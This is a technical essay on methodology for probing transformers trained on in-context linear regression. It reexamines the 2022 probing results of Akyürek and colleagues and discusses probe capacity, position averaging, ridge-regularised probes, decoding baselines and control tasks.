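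The main model and the control were trained separately, so the comparison reflects every difference between them. For instance, the control only adds up coordinates and can discard the earlier labels, while the main model has to keep them in some form to learn from the prompt. Higher probe error on the control is compatible with the main model computing the moment vector, but also with it only keeping the information needed to compute that vector in a form the probe can easily use.

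### Few examples, and the authors' own caution

In eight dimensions, Akyürek and colleagues found that the model's answers were not exactly linear in the new input when the prompt held fewer than eight examples. This complicates the idea that the network stores a weight vector and applies it. If it estimated the weights from the examples and took an exact dot product with the new input, its answers would be perfectly linear in that input, however poor the estimate. Imprecise multiplication could cause some curvature, but the curvature should then persist with many examples, unless the imprecision depends on how settled the estimate is. More likely, the model does something other than a plain dot product when the examples don't determine the weight vector.

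These small departures are compatible with the close match to minimum-norm least squares, because the match is an average over squared differences. They matter more for probing, because no single weight vector can reproduce answers that are not exactly linear. A probe that decodes the minimum-norm weights has therefore found a vector whose predictions are close to the model's, but which can't be all of what the model uses.

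In their abstract, Akyürek and colleagues call the probing results "preliminary evidence" that trained models share algorithmic features with textbook predictors, and they say only that models "may" rediscover standard estimation algorithms. In the conference version of the abstract, the wording is that late layers "encode" weight vectors and moment matrices (the paper's name for X^T y). In the preprint version, it is that they "non-linearly encode" them. The preprint wording matches the results, since the MLP beat the linear probe on both targets. A reader who sees only the conference abstract could easily assume that a linear probe was enough. Both versions refer to late layers, but the moment vector was most decodable at layer 8 of 16.

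### Later tests of the same claim

The authors released their code, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the probing experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up from the original team is *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied a different task. It probed for counts of short token sequences in the prompt and found that transformers encoded them better than other architectures did. This supports the general method but doesn't test the regression result.

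The recent papers that bear most directly on the 2022 study challenge its behavioural findings. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer modelled on GPT-2 with 40 examples per prompt, in 20 dimensions. In one experiment, they restricted the training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace, then tested the model on inputs from that subspace, from the ten perpendicular directions, and from the full space. Least squares works on all three, but the transformer worked only on inputs like those it had trained on. Restricting the weights to a subspace, instead of the inputs, gave very similar results.

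They conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these models generalize. The result rules out a network that runs least squares on every input, but it is weaker evidence about what the network computes on prompts like those it was trained on. When the training inputs never leave a subspace, the training loss doesn't constrain how the model treats other directions, so a network could run a textbook algorithm inside the subspace and produce nonsense outside it.

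The Bayes account predicts that a model trained on restricted weights will fail on weights outside the restriction. If every w in training lies in a ten-dimensional subspace, the posterior mean lies there too. An ideal model would learn this subspace, need only ten noiseless examples instead of 20, and get the wrong answer whenever a test prompt used a w from outside it. This failure would show that the model had learned the prior, as the ridge results of Akyürek and colleagues suggest their model did.

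Hill and colleagues also found that, even on the training distribution, the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. There were already signs of this in the results from Garg and colleagues. With 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, least squares has zero error, while their transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02. In these papers, a "match" to least squares means that the difference is small compared with the size of the labels, not that the network solves the equations to the precision of a numerical routine.

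Hill and colleagues also examined the hidden states just before the model's final readout. For prompts like those in training, the states varied mostly along a few stable directions, and the top two singular vectors (the directions of greatest variation) tended to be the same across prompts. Unfamiliar prompts lacked this pattern, which correlated strongly with low loss. The analysis can indicate when a model is likely to fail, but it doesn't decode a target such as the moment vector or w, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2022 probe results.

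*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. The transformer became less accurate when the distribution of the labels changed but the spectrum of the input matrix did not. Gradient descent should be almost unaffected by such a change, because its convergence rate depends on the spectrum. BaseConv, a different architecture applied iteratively, had 10,000 times less error on unfamiliar labels. The paper takes the transformer's brittleness as a sign that it is not running a standard numerical algorithm.

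Failure under a shift in scale is evidence against an exact algorithm, but it is compatible with the kind a transformer could implement, an approximate algorithm that works over a limited range. The feed-forward multiplication in the construction from Akyürek and colleagues is accurate only for small numbers, so a transformer with parameters set by hand to run gradient descent could also fail on labels larger than it was designed for.

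Two papers from 2026 avoid probes by studying models small enough to understand from their parameters. Both use linear attention and simple linear regression, with one input variable, a slope and an intercept. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the test prompts held 50 examples, and the model's predictions at 100 evenly spaced new inputs lay almost exactly on the least-squares line. When the researchers set all but one of the model's output weights to zero, the remaining output still nearly reproduced the line, as their hand-built construction predicted. Its companion, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), adds causal masking. In that model, one part of the output captured the slope precisely and another corrected the intercept.

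Removing parts of the network and checking how its answer changes tests the mechanism more directly than decoding does, because it shows which components the prediction depends on. But these models are far simpler than the 16-layer softmax transformer of 2022, and a mechanism found in a one-variable problem may not carry over to four dimensions, let alone 20.

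## How the choice of probe changes the answer

The best probe in the 2022 experiment was a two-layer MLP that read a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions. The researchers trained a separate probe for each number of examples in the prompt. An alternative is to fit a single linear map to one hidden state and use it for prompts of every length. The two designs can give opposite answers about the same transformer, because a flexible probe can carry out part of the regression itself.

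### Linear probes and MLPs

Suppose that, after ten noiseless examples in four dimensions, a hidden state holds X^T X and the moment vector X^T y. The symmetric matrix has ten distinct entries and the vector has four. These 14 numbers determine the least-squares weights, but the network still has to solve four equations to get the weights.

An MLP probe can solve the normal equations itself. The formula (X^T X)^-1 X^T y is the same for every prompt, so an MLP trained on enough prompts can learn to approximate it, and it will score well on held-out prompts too. Akyürek and colleagues used an MLP with 512 hidden units and GeLU, the activation function that multiplies numbers in their own constructions. A high score from such a probe means that the hidden state contains enough information to compute the weights, but the transformer may not have computed them.

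A linear probe can't solve the least-squares equations. Reversing the sign of w reverses the moment vector and the least-squares weights but leaves X^T X unchanged, so a linear probe can use only the moment vector, not the ten matrix entries. This limits its R^2 here to two-thirds, however many prompts the researchers use to fit it. A linear probe with an R^2 of 0.95 would be much better evidence that the network had computed something closer to the weights than the moment vector.

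A probe doesn't need to be very flexible to do some of the work. The second iterate of gradient descent from zero is

2η X^T y − η² X^T X X^T y,

where η is the step size. A probe that can multiply pairs of numbers can compute this from the 14 numbers above. The third iterate needs products of three numbers, the fourth needs products of four, and so on. Decoding a series of iterates with an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the network runs gradient descent.

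Linear probes have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a quantity that the network stores nonlinearly. For example, a network could store a two-dimensional w as a length r and a direction (cos θ, sin θ). These three numbers determine w exactly, but a linear probe can't multiply them to get the coordinates r cos θ and r sin θ. If w is standard normal, the best linear probe has an R^2 of only π/4, about 0.79. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* lists several curved representations that researchers have found in language models, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for numbers.

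Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that polynomial probes are the natural step beyond linear ones. They prove that if two models produce identical output scores, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift relates their final hidden states. They argue that a good family of probes should therefore be unaffected by such a change of coordinates, and show that the only families with finitely many parameters that meet this condition are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree one. A full degree-two probe on 512 numbers has 131,841 coefficients per output, compared with 513 for a linear probe, so in practice they use products of a few linear readings. On a task that required combining information from different tokens, such a probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on AUROC, which measures how reliably a probe ranks positive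 cases above negative ones.

The theorem's proof requires at least as many output scores as hidden dimensions. Language models usually satisfy this, but a regression transformer outputs a single number, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Degree-two probes are still a useful intermediate option for regression, as long as researchers remember that the probes themselves can multiply an input by its label.

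An MLP probe can also help test whether a linear probe failed because it was linear. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran both kinds on small sequence models. Where the linear probe did poorly, the MLP did no better (in one case the MLP scored 0.525 and the linear probe 0.560), which suggests that linearity was not the problem.

### The debate over probe capacity

Researchers who study language models had argued for years about how complex a probe should be before anyone probed a regression transformer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the argument. Many researchers preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might find features that the network doesn't use. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe is the right one, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states hold about the target.

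When a noiseless prompt has at least as many examples as dimensions, the raw inputs and labels determine w. A sufficiently complex probe could then recover w from the prompt alone, so the amount of information about w in the hidden states is of little interest. A restricted probe is a better test of whether the network has put w into a form that its later layers could use.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a test for excess probe capacity. They gave each word a random label and defined a probe's selectivity as how much more accurate it was on the real labels than on the random ones. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective. MLPs were still the most accurate at predicting grammatical links between words, the harder of the two tasks, so simpler probes probably could not extract some of that information.

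Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort as well as accuracy. Their measure of effort was the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits that describe the probe. They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with parts of speech as the real labels and random tags as the control. At the lowest layer, an MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags took 163 kilobits to send and the random ones took 267. At the next layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470.

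Selectivity would not expose an MLP that solves the regression from the 14 numbers. Random labels only help detect a probe that memorizes, and this MLP has learned a formula that holds on every prompt. It would do well on real targets and fail on random ones, so it would have high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as a sign that the representation encodes the target. Voita and Titov's measure is more useful here, because a probe should need many more prompts to learn to invert a matrix than to copy out four coordinates. Researchers could check this by plotting R^2 against the number of prompts used to fit the probe.

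The capacity problem also affects interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) studied a method that translates hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps a variable's value between two prompts, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for a sentence-completion task with 100% accuracy, although the models couldn't do the task. An intervention that uses a powerful nonlinear translation can therefore succeed without revealing how the network works.

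### Averaging over positions

A probe that averages hidden states over positions can add up the examples itself. Suppose a transformer multiplies each input by its label and leaves the product at that example's y-token. For the running three-example prompt, the y-tokens would hold (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −4). The network hasn't added these products, so no token holds their sum, the moment vector (3, −3).

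A probe like the one from 2022 can still decode the weight vector perfectly. It puts a weight of 1/3 on each y-token, which gives an average of (1, −1), and its linear readout multiplies this by three. The network only processed each example separately, and the probe combined the results.

If each y-token held only its own example's product, a linear probe on the last y-token could read only the last product. With standard normal inputs and weights and no noise, its R^2 for the moment vector would be (n + d + 1)/(n(d + 2)), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. For d = 4, this is 0.25 after ten examples and about 0.19 after 40. If the network had added up the products at that token, the R^2 would be 1. A large gap between the averaging probe and the single-token probe would therefore indicate that the averaging probe was doing the addition.

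A probe that combines averaging with an MLP is a worse test of whether the network computed the weights, because the probe can compute them itself. Suppose the inputs are four-dimensional and each y-token holds 14 products from its own example: the ten distinct products of pairs of input coordinates and the four products of the input with the label. Averaging over the y-tokens gives X^T X / n and X^T y / n. The factors of n cancel in the least-squares formula, so the MLP can compute the weights from these averages. In principle, the 2022 design could therefore find the least-squares weights in a network that never combined two examples.

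Akyürek and colleagues took the probe's failure at the input layer as a sign that its success deeper in the network was not trivial. But the input tokens contain no products. In four dimensions, averaging them leaves five numbers that vary between prompts, a weighted average of the labels and one of each input coordinate. No MLP can recover from these which label belongs to which input. The failure shows that later layers compute something the probe needs, but multiplying within each example might be enough for the probe to succeed.

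The learned position weights are better evidence of whether the probe was adding up examples. For short prompts, it relied mostly on the last y-token, so it wasn't adding them up. For longer prompts, it spread its weight evenly over the y-tokens after the fourth, as expected when the target is the least-squares weight vector. If the target were the moment vector, a probe that did the addition would also spread its weight evenly, but over all the y-tokens, including the first four. The paper doesn't report the pattern separately for the two targets, so a single-token probe would be needed to settle whether the probe did the addition.

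Single-token probes can miss quantities that the network spreads over several tokens. For example, in the Newton construction from Fu and colleagues, no token holds the whole approximate inverse matrix, so a single-token probe for the matrix would fail even though the network uses it. One solution is to use an averaging probe to find the relevant tokens, then fit a simpler probe at the most important one.

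### One probe for each prompt length, or one for all

Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each number of examples, so each probe could learn its own way of reading the hidden states. All 40 probes could therefore score highly even if the network encoded the weight vector in 40 unrelated ways. A common code is much more natural if the network keeps a running estimate and updates it with each example. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a layer that corrects the estimate after the fifth example can do the same after the sixth if the estimate is in the same form. Only a probe shared across prompt lengths tests for a common code.

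Shared probes are sensitive to how researchers define the target. Softmax attention computes averages, so a network might store the moment vector divided by n, the number of examples. A separate linear probe for each n would then recover the moment vector perfectly, because each can multiply by its own n. A shared linear probe has to use one multiplier for every n. Its R^2 would be about 0.65 if it were fitted to noiseless four-dimensional prompts with 1 to 40 examples, with equal numbers of prompts at each length. The R^2 would be 1 if the target were the averaged vector instead.

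A similar issue arose with OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe can recover the board from the model's hidden states if each square is labelled "current player", "opponent" or "empty". Black and white take turns, so the current player's colour changes with every move. A separate probe for each move number could learn whether "current player" meant black or white at that point. A linear probe for black and white that is shared across moves would have to handle both cases with the same weights.

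Between these two extremes, a regression probe could use one matrix for all prompt lengths and a separate scaling factor for each. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* applied a related idea to OthelloGPT. It replaced 192 separate linear directions, one for each combination of square and label, with one vector per square and one per label, which the probe combines. This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with less than 60% of the parameters, while a general method for compressing the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%. The paper does not claim that the model represents the board this way.

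A stricter test is to fit a shared probe on prompts with up to 20 examples and apply it to longer ones. If it still works, the network uses the same code at lengths not used to fit the probe. Researchers should report the results by length, because the scale of the moment vector changes with length. In four dimensions, the variance of each coordinate grows from 6 after one example to 1,800 after 40, so a combined R^2 mostly reflects the longest prompts. A good score at every length would show that the network has a code it could update, although it might still compute each estimate from scratch.

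### Fitting the probe

Different ways of fitting a probe can give very different directions, even with the same hidden states, target and linear form. Emneby and colleagues compared probes fitted by ordinary least squares and by ridge regression. The ridge penalty applies to the probe's weights and is separate from any penalty in the prompt's regression problem.

They analyse the hidden states in terms of their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the states vary without being correlated with one another. Because of this, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each direction. The probe's weight on a direction is

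cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the states' position along that direction and the target, λ is the penalty and n is now the number of prompts used to fit the probe. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

Without a penalty, a direction with very small variance can get a very large weight. Suppose the target has variance 1, and the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the target. Another direction is unrelated to the target and has standard deviation 0.001. With 10,000 prompts, chance alone typically gives it a covariance with the target of size 0.001/√10,000 = 0.00001. Dividing each covariance by the direction's variance gives weights of 0.9 on the direction the network uses and 10 on the unrelated one. The probe therefore points 85 degrees away from the direction the network uses. Its predictions are still good, because the unrelated direction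 varies so little that it adds only about 0.01 to a typical prediction.

The problem appears when researchers use the probe to edit a hidden state. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 moves the state by about 0.009 along the direction the network uses and by 0.099 along the irrelevant one, so the network's variable hardly changes. With a penalty of λ = 100, the probe's weights on these directions become about 0.89 and 0.001. The smallest such edit then moves the state by 1.12 along the direction the network uses and by about 0.001 along the irrelevant one.

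Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The target was the belief state, the probability of each of the three hidden states given the symbols so far. The correct prediction for any belief state is known exactly, so they could edit the belief state and check the transformer's output against the right answer.

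The second model was Llama-2-7B, Meta's open language model, which they probed for people's birth years. They read the hidden state at the last token of 8,000 names of people born in the 20th century. To test a direction, they replaced the value of one person's hidden state along it with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's.

For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains directions on the results of interventions. They also fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one whose interventions worked best. In the table, probe loss is the squared error in decoding the target, and intervention loss is the squared error in the model's output after an edit.

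| Model | How the direction was found | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
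| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe decoded the target best but was almost useless for changing the output. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was the same as with no edit. The ridge probe decoded less accurately but came close to the directions trained on interventions. On Llama-2-7B, it gave little weight to the direction with the most variance, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction, so the ridge probe was not simply picking high-variance directions.

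Testing on held-out data revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in only one model. On Llama-2-7B, the probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on new ones, which is unsurprising because it was fit to 4,096 directions with 6,400 prompts. On the hidden Markov transformer, the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but editing hidden states with it had almost no effect.

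The theory also doesn't cover the result for the hidden Markov transformer. For the figures in the table, the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise to create chance correlations. They don't say where the small covariances came from. One direction with a variance of about 10^-18 accounted for over 90% of the probe's squared weight. The probed states came directly after layer normalization, which subtracts each state's mean and so leaves one direction with almost no variance except rounding error. This may be the same direction, but the researchers didn't test that.

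Neither model does in-context regression. The hidden Markov transformer is the closer comparison, because its belief state is a posterior that changes with each symbol, much as the ridge weights change with each example. The formula for the probe's weights applies to any linear probe fitted by squared error, including one for w. Regression researchers can generate unlimited prompts, which reduces chance correlations. But the hidden states of a regression transformer probably contain many quantities that are genuinely correlated with w, some of which may be faint leftovers that the later layers ignore. More data would not remove those correlations, and an unpenalized probe could rely on them.

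It is less clear how much this affects the 2022 results. Akyürek and colleagues trained their probes with the Adam optimizer instead of solving for the least-squares weights directly. Plain gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance, so stopping it early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter, which makes this effect harder to predict.

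The penalty λ is also hard to choose. Emneby and colleagues recommend the value whose interventions work best, because choosing by decoding accuracy would have favoured the least-squares probe on the hidden Markov transformer. This method should be practical for regression, where the correct answer after an edit is the dot product of the edited w and the new input. A given λ has a stronger effect on layers with small activations, so using the same value at every layer could make w appear to emerge with depth when only the scale of the activations has changed.

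## Baselines and controls for a decoding score

Suppose a linear probe decodes the weight vector w from a transformer's hidden states with an R^2 of 0.95, on noiseless four-dimensional prompts. This would be good evidence after eight examples that the hidden states hold more than the moment vector X^T y, but weak evidence after 40, because by then a probe could reach 0.89 from the moment vector alone.

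In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026; Pranjal Garg, not the lead author of the 2022 regression study) proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best R^2 possible from some restricted information, such as a simple summary of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful number is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers: (R^2 − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Researchers usually have to estimate the floor and ceiling from samples, but they can calculate both for noiseless regression with normal inputs.

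### The moment-vector baseline

Let S = X^T X. With noiseless labels, the moment vector is m = S w. Standard normal inputs and weights favour no direction, so the best linear readout of w from m is a single multiple of m. Its R^2 is the squared correlation

(E[w·m])^2 / (E[w·w] E[m·m]),

where E is the average over prompts. The three averages are:

- E[w·w] = d, because w has d coordinates with variance 1.
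- E[w·m] = E[w^T S w], which equals the average of the sum of S's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is a sum of n squared standard normals and averages n, so the total is nd.
- E[m·m] = E[w^T S^2 w], which equals the average of the sum of all the squared entries of S. A diagonal entry has mean n and variance 2n, so its square averages n^2 + 2n. An off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and variance n. Adding d of the former and d(d − 1) of the latter gives nd(n + d + 1).

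Therefore R^2 = (nd)^2 / (d · nd(n + d + 1)) = n/(n + d + 1).

The best multiple of m is E[w·m]/E[m·m] = 1/(n + d + 1), the optimal step size that Ahn and colleagues found for one layer of linear attention. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) derives the step size as a similar ratio, with the ridge weights in place of w.

The table gives the baseline for d = 4, along with the best R^2 from a linear combination of the first two gradient descent iterates and the best from the whole prompt.

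| Examples | Moment vector | First two iterates | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 |

Two examples determine only two of the four components of w, so no probe can achieve an R^2 above 0.50. After eight examples, an R^2 of 0.95 closes 87% of the gap between the score from the moment vector alone and the score from the whole prompt. After 40 examples, the same R^2 closes only 55% of that gap, and two steps of gradient descent would be enough to explain it.

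A squared correlation is the same in both directions, so a probe for the moment vector would also score 0.89 after 40 examples on a network that held only w. With long prompts, successful probes for both quantities are therefore weak evidence that the network represents both.

If the target is the minimum-norm least-squares weights, the baseline with n < d examples is d/(n + d + 1). In four dimensions, it falls from 0.67 after one example to 0.44 after four, then rises following the formula for w. The two targets are therefore easiest to tell apart when the number of examples equals the dimension.

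Label noise lowers both the floor and the ceiling for a probe's score. If the noise has variance σ², the moment vector's R^2 for w becomes n/(n + d + 1 + σ²). With eight examples, four dimensions and σ² = 1, this is 0.57. The exact least-squares weights would score only 0.75, so a probe that scored 0.75 would be doing well.

The formula covers only linear probes. An MLP can also use the length of the moment vector X^T y, which carries some information about the size of S, so the right baseline for an MLP probe is the same MLP trained on X^T y.

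### Decoding what the moment vector misses

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why subtracting the baseline score from the probe's score can mislead. A hidden state that holds exactly the information the baseline lacks could score lower than the baseline, even though the two together predict the target perfectly.

For example, suppose a layer holds only the residual r = w − m/(n + d + 1), the part of w that the moment vector doesn't predict. With eight examples in four dimensions, a probe on this layer has an R^2 of 0.38 for w, and the moment vector has an R^2 of 0.62. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −0.23, which makes the layer look less informative than a simple sum.

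Hewitt and colleagues instead use conditional probing. They fit one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the hidden state together, then report the difference in their scores. In the example, m/(n + d + 1) and r add up to w, so the combined probe recovers w exactly and the gain is 0.38. Dividing the gain by the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained gives the partial R^2, which here is 1. A network that held the first two gradient descent iterates would have a partial R^2 of 0.46, so a value well above that would also rule out two steps of gradient descent.

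A probe for r needs the moment vector as an input along with the hidden state. Without it, the probe fails in the most important case, when the hidden state holds w itself. A linear probe for r then has an R^2 of only 0.38 after eight examples and 0.11 after 40, because it has no moment vector to subtract.

Conditioning on a baseline can also change how layers compare. With plain subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer scored 0.04 bits higher than its second on coarse parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning on the input layer halved this lead. In a regression transformer, a raw probe for w could appear to improve with depth just because later layers hold a cleaner copy of the moment vector, while a partial probe would not show this improvement.

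A high partial R^2 shows that the hidden states contain information about w beyond the moment vector. With a linear probe, this is good evidence that the network has partly corrected for overlapping inputs. With an MLP probe, the hidden states may contain only X^T X, which the probe could then combine with the moment vector to estimate w.

### Input layers and untrained networks

Probing the input layer tests whether a probe could compute the target from raw tokens. By the sign-reversal argument, a linear probe always fails this test in regression, so almost any layer that multiplies inputs by labels will beat this baseline. The comparison is more informative for an MLP probe, especially one that receives the whole prompt at once.

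An untrained network with the same architecture is a harder baseline to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

The hidden states of a regression transformer with random parameters can contain some information about w. Attention with random parameters often spreads its weight widely, so one token may hold roughly the average input and the average label. A feed-forward network can multiply these two averages. The product is the moment vector of a prompt whose only example is the average input and label, so the best linear readout of w from it has R^2 = 1/(d + 2), or 0.17 in four dimensions, however many examples the actual prompt contains. Several layers of random mixing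 might provide more information about w, so researchers should measure this baseline.

A higher decoding score than an untrained network's shows that training made the target easier to decode, but not that learning from the prompt was responsible, since training on any task that uses the same tokens could have had the same effect.

### A model trained on one fixed weight vector

Akyürek and colleagues address this with a control model trained on the same kind of tokens but always with w equal to the vector of ones. For probing, they gave it prompts with weights drawn from a normal distribution, as they did for the main model. Otherwise, the least-squares weights would have been constant once the prompt held four examples, leaving nothing to decode.

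The control model can discard the labels, so it may lose the only information about w when given prompts with random weights. Any network that learns from its examples keeps that information, whether it runs gradient descent, solves the equations directly or copies the labels of nearby inputs.

The control can therefore distinguish models that learn in context from models that don't, but it can't tell which regression algorithm a model uses. The prompts with random weights are also unlike anything the control model saw in training, which may make its hidden states harder to decode for reasons unrelated to in-context learning.

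A more demanding control would have to use the labels without solving the regression. For example, researchers could train a transformer on ordinary prompts, with a new w each time, but with (m · x)/(n + d + 1) as the target instead of w · x. From the examples, this model would need only the moment vector m. If a linear probe decoded w equally well from this model and from the ordinary one, the score would not be evidence that the ordinary model computes least squares. The two models would differ only in their training targets, so comparing them would also remove most of the other differences between the 2022 model and its control.

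### Control tasks with random targets

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the network the same but replace the probe's target with random labels, giving each word the same label wherever it appears. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

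This control works because words recur. In regression, the inputs are continuous and almost never repeat, so a probe can't memorize anything that would help it on new prompts. The usual adaptation is to shuffle the targets between examples. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) does this for models of satellite images and defines selectivity as the R^2 on real targets minus the R^2 on shuffled ones. With plenty of regression prompts, a probe on shuffled targets would score about 0, so this selectivity would be about the same as the ordinary R^2.

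Shuffling is more useful when prompts are scarce. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. This score can correct for overfitting. For example, when a least-squares probe on 512 numbers is fitted to 1,000 prompts, overfitting roughly doubles its error on new prompts, for real and shuffled targets alike. A probe that could reach an R^2 of 0.51 with unlimited prompts would then have an R^2 of about 0, but its score relative to shuffled targets would still be 0.51 because the doubling cancels in the ratio. The cancellation is exact only under idealized assumptions, such as normally distributed hidden states. Generating more prompts is better where possible.

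Some recent controls test whether a probe relies on position, which recurs across inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by using position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other. *Refit the Probe* instead shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes scored within 0.003 of the score that position alone gives.

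In regression, any target whose average depends on the number of examples, n, needs a position control. Each diagonal entry of X^T X averages n, so a probe that used only the number of examples would reach an R^2 of 0.76 on these entries if prompt lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 40 examples. Shuffling targets among prompts of the same length would reveal this. The moment vector and the least-squares weights average zero at every length, so position alone can't predict them.

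None of these controls would detect an MLP probe that solves the regression itself from X^T X and X^T y. Detecting this requires a random target that is about as hard to compute as the least-squares weights. One option is (X^T X)^-1 R X^T y, where R is a fixed random rotation. Computing it also requires inverting X^T X, but no regression method needs this target. If an MLP probe decodes it nearly as well as the least-squares weights, the probe is probably doing the inversion. The test needs a moderate number of examples, because with many examples X^T X is close to a multiple of the identity. The rotated target is then close to R w, which a linear probe can read from w.

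*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks in general, that random labels are absent from the hidden states. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, and hidden states usually encode the word's identity. The paper's own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection is weaker against the rotated target. If a probe decodes that target because the hidden states contain X^T X and X^T y, it could also have computed the least-squares weights from them, which is what the control is meant to detect.

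### Prompts from another distribution

With standard normal inputs, the weight vector w and the moment vector are similar because every input direction has the same variance. Researchers can distinguish them by fitting a probe on prompts with these inputs, freezing it, and applying it to prompts where the input variance differs between directions.

Suppose the probe was fitted after 40 examples in four dimensions and actually reads the moment vector m, which it multiplies by 1/45. If new prompts raise the variance of the first input coordinate from 1 to 4, the probe's estimate of the first weight will be about 3.6 times the true value, and its R^2 for that weight will fall to −6.4. A probe that reads w itself would be unaffected if the network still estimates w correctly. The probe has to stay frozen, because refitting it on the new prompts would raise the moment vector's R^2 for the first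 weight to 0.94.

Changing the number of examples is a weaker test than changing the covariance. A probe that reads the moment vector and was fitted after eight examples would have an R^2 of −4.5 after 40. But if the network stores the moment vector divided by n, as softmax attention naturally does, the R^2 would be 0.80. Dividing by n doesn't help the probe when the covariance changes.

A frozen probe can also fail because the transformer itself fails. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found that one layer of linear attention learns regression in context but fails when the input distribution changes, even after training on varied covariances. Larger transformers tolerate some changes in the inputs. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), where each prompt's weights come from a small set of possible vectors, the transformer handled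 inputs scaled by factors between 0.33 and 2 but not by much larger factors. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that performance on ten-dimensional nonlinear problems collapsed when the researchers rescaled the labels or widened the input range, changes that classical estimators handled exactly.

The remedy is to train the transformer on inputs with varied covariances before probing it. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) drew a separate variance between 0 and 2 for each input coordinate in every training prompt, and the resulting model handled unfamiliar covariances better. Researchers could then fit the probe on some covariances and test it on others. They should report the transformer's own prediction error on the same prompts and, if it no longer estimates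 w well, use the weights implied by its predictions as the probe's target.

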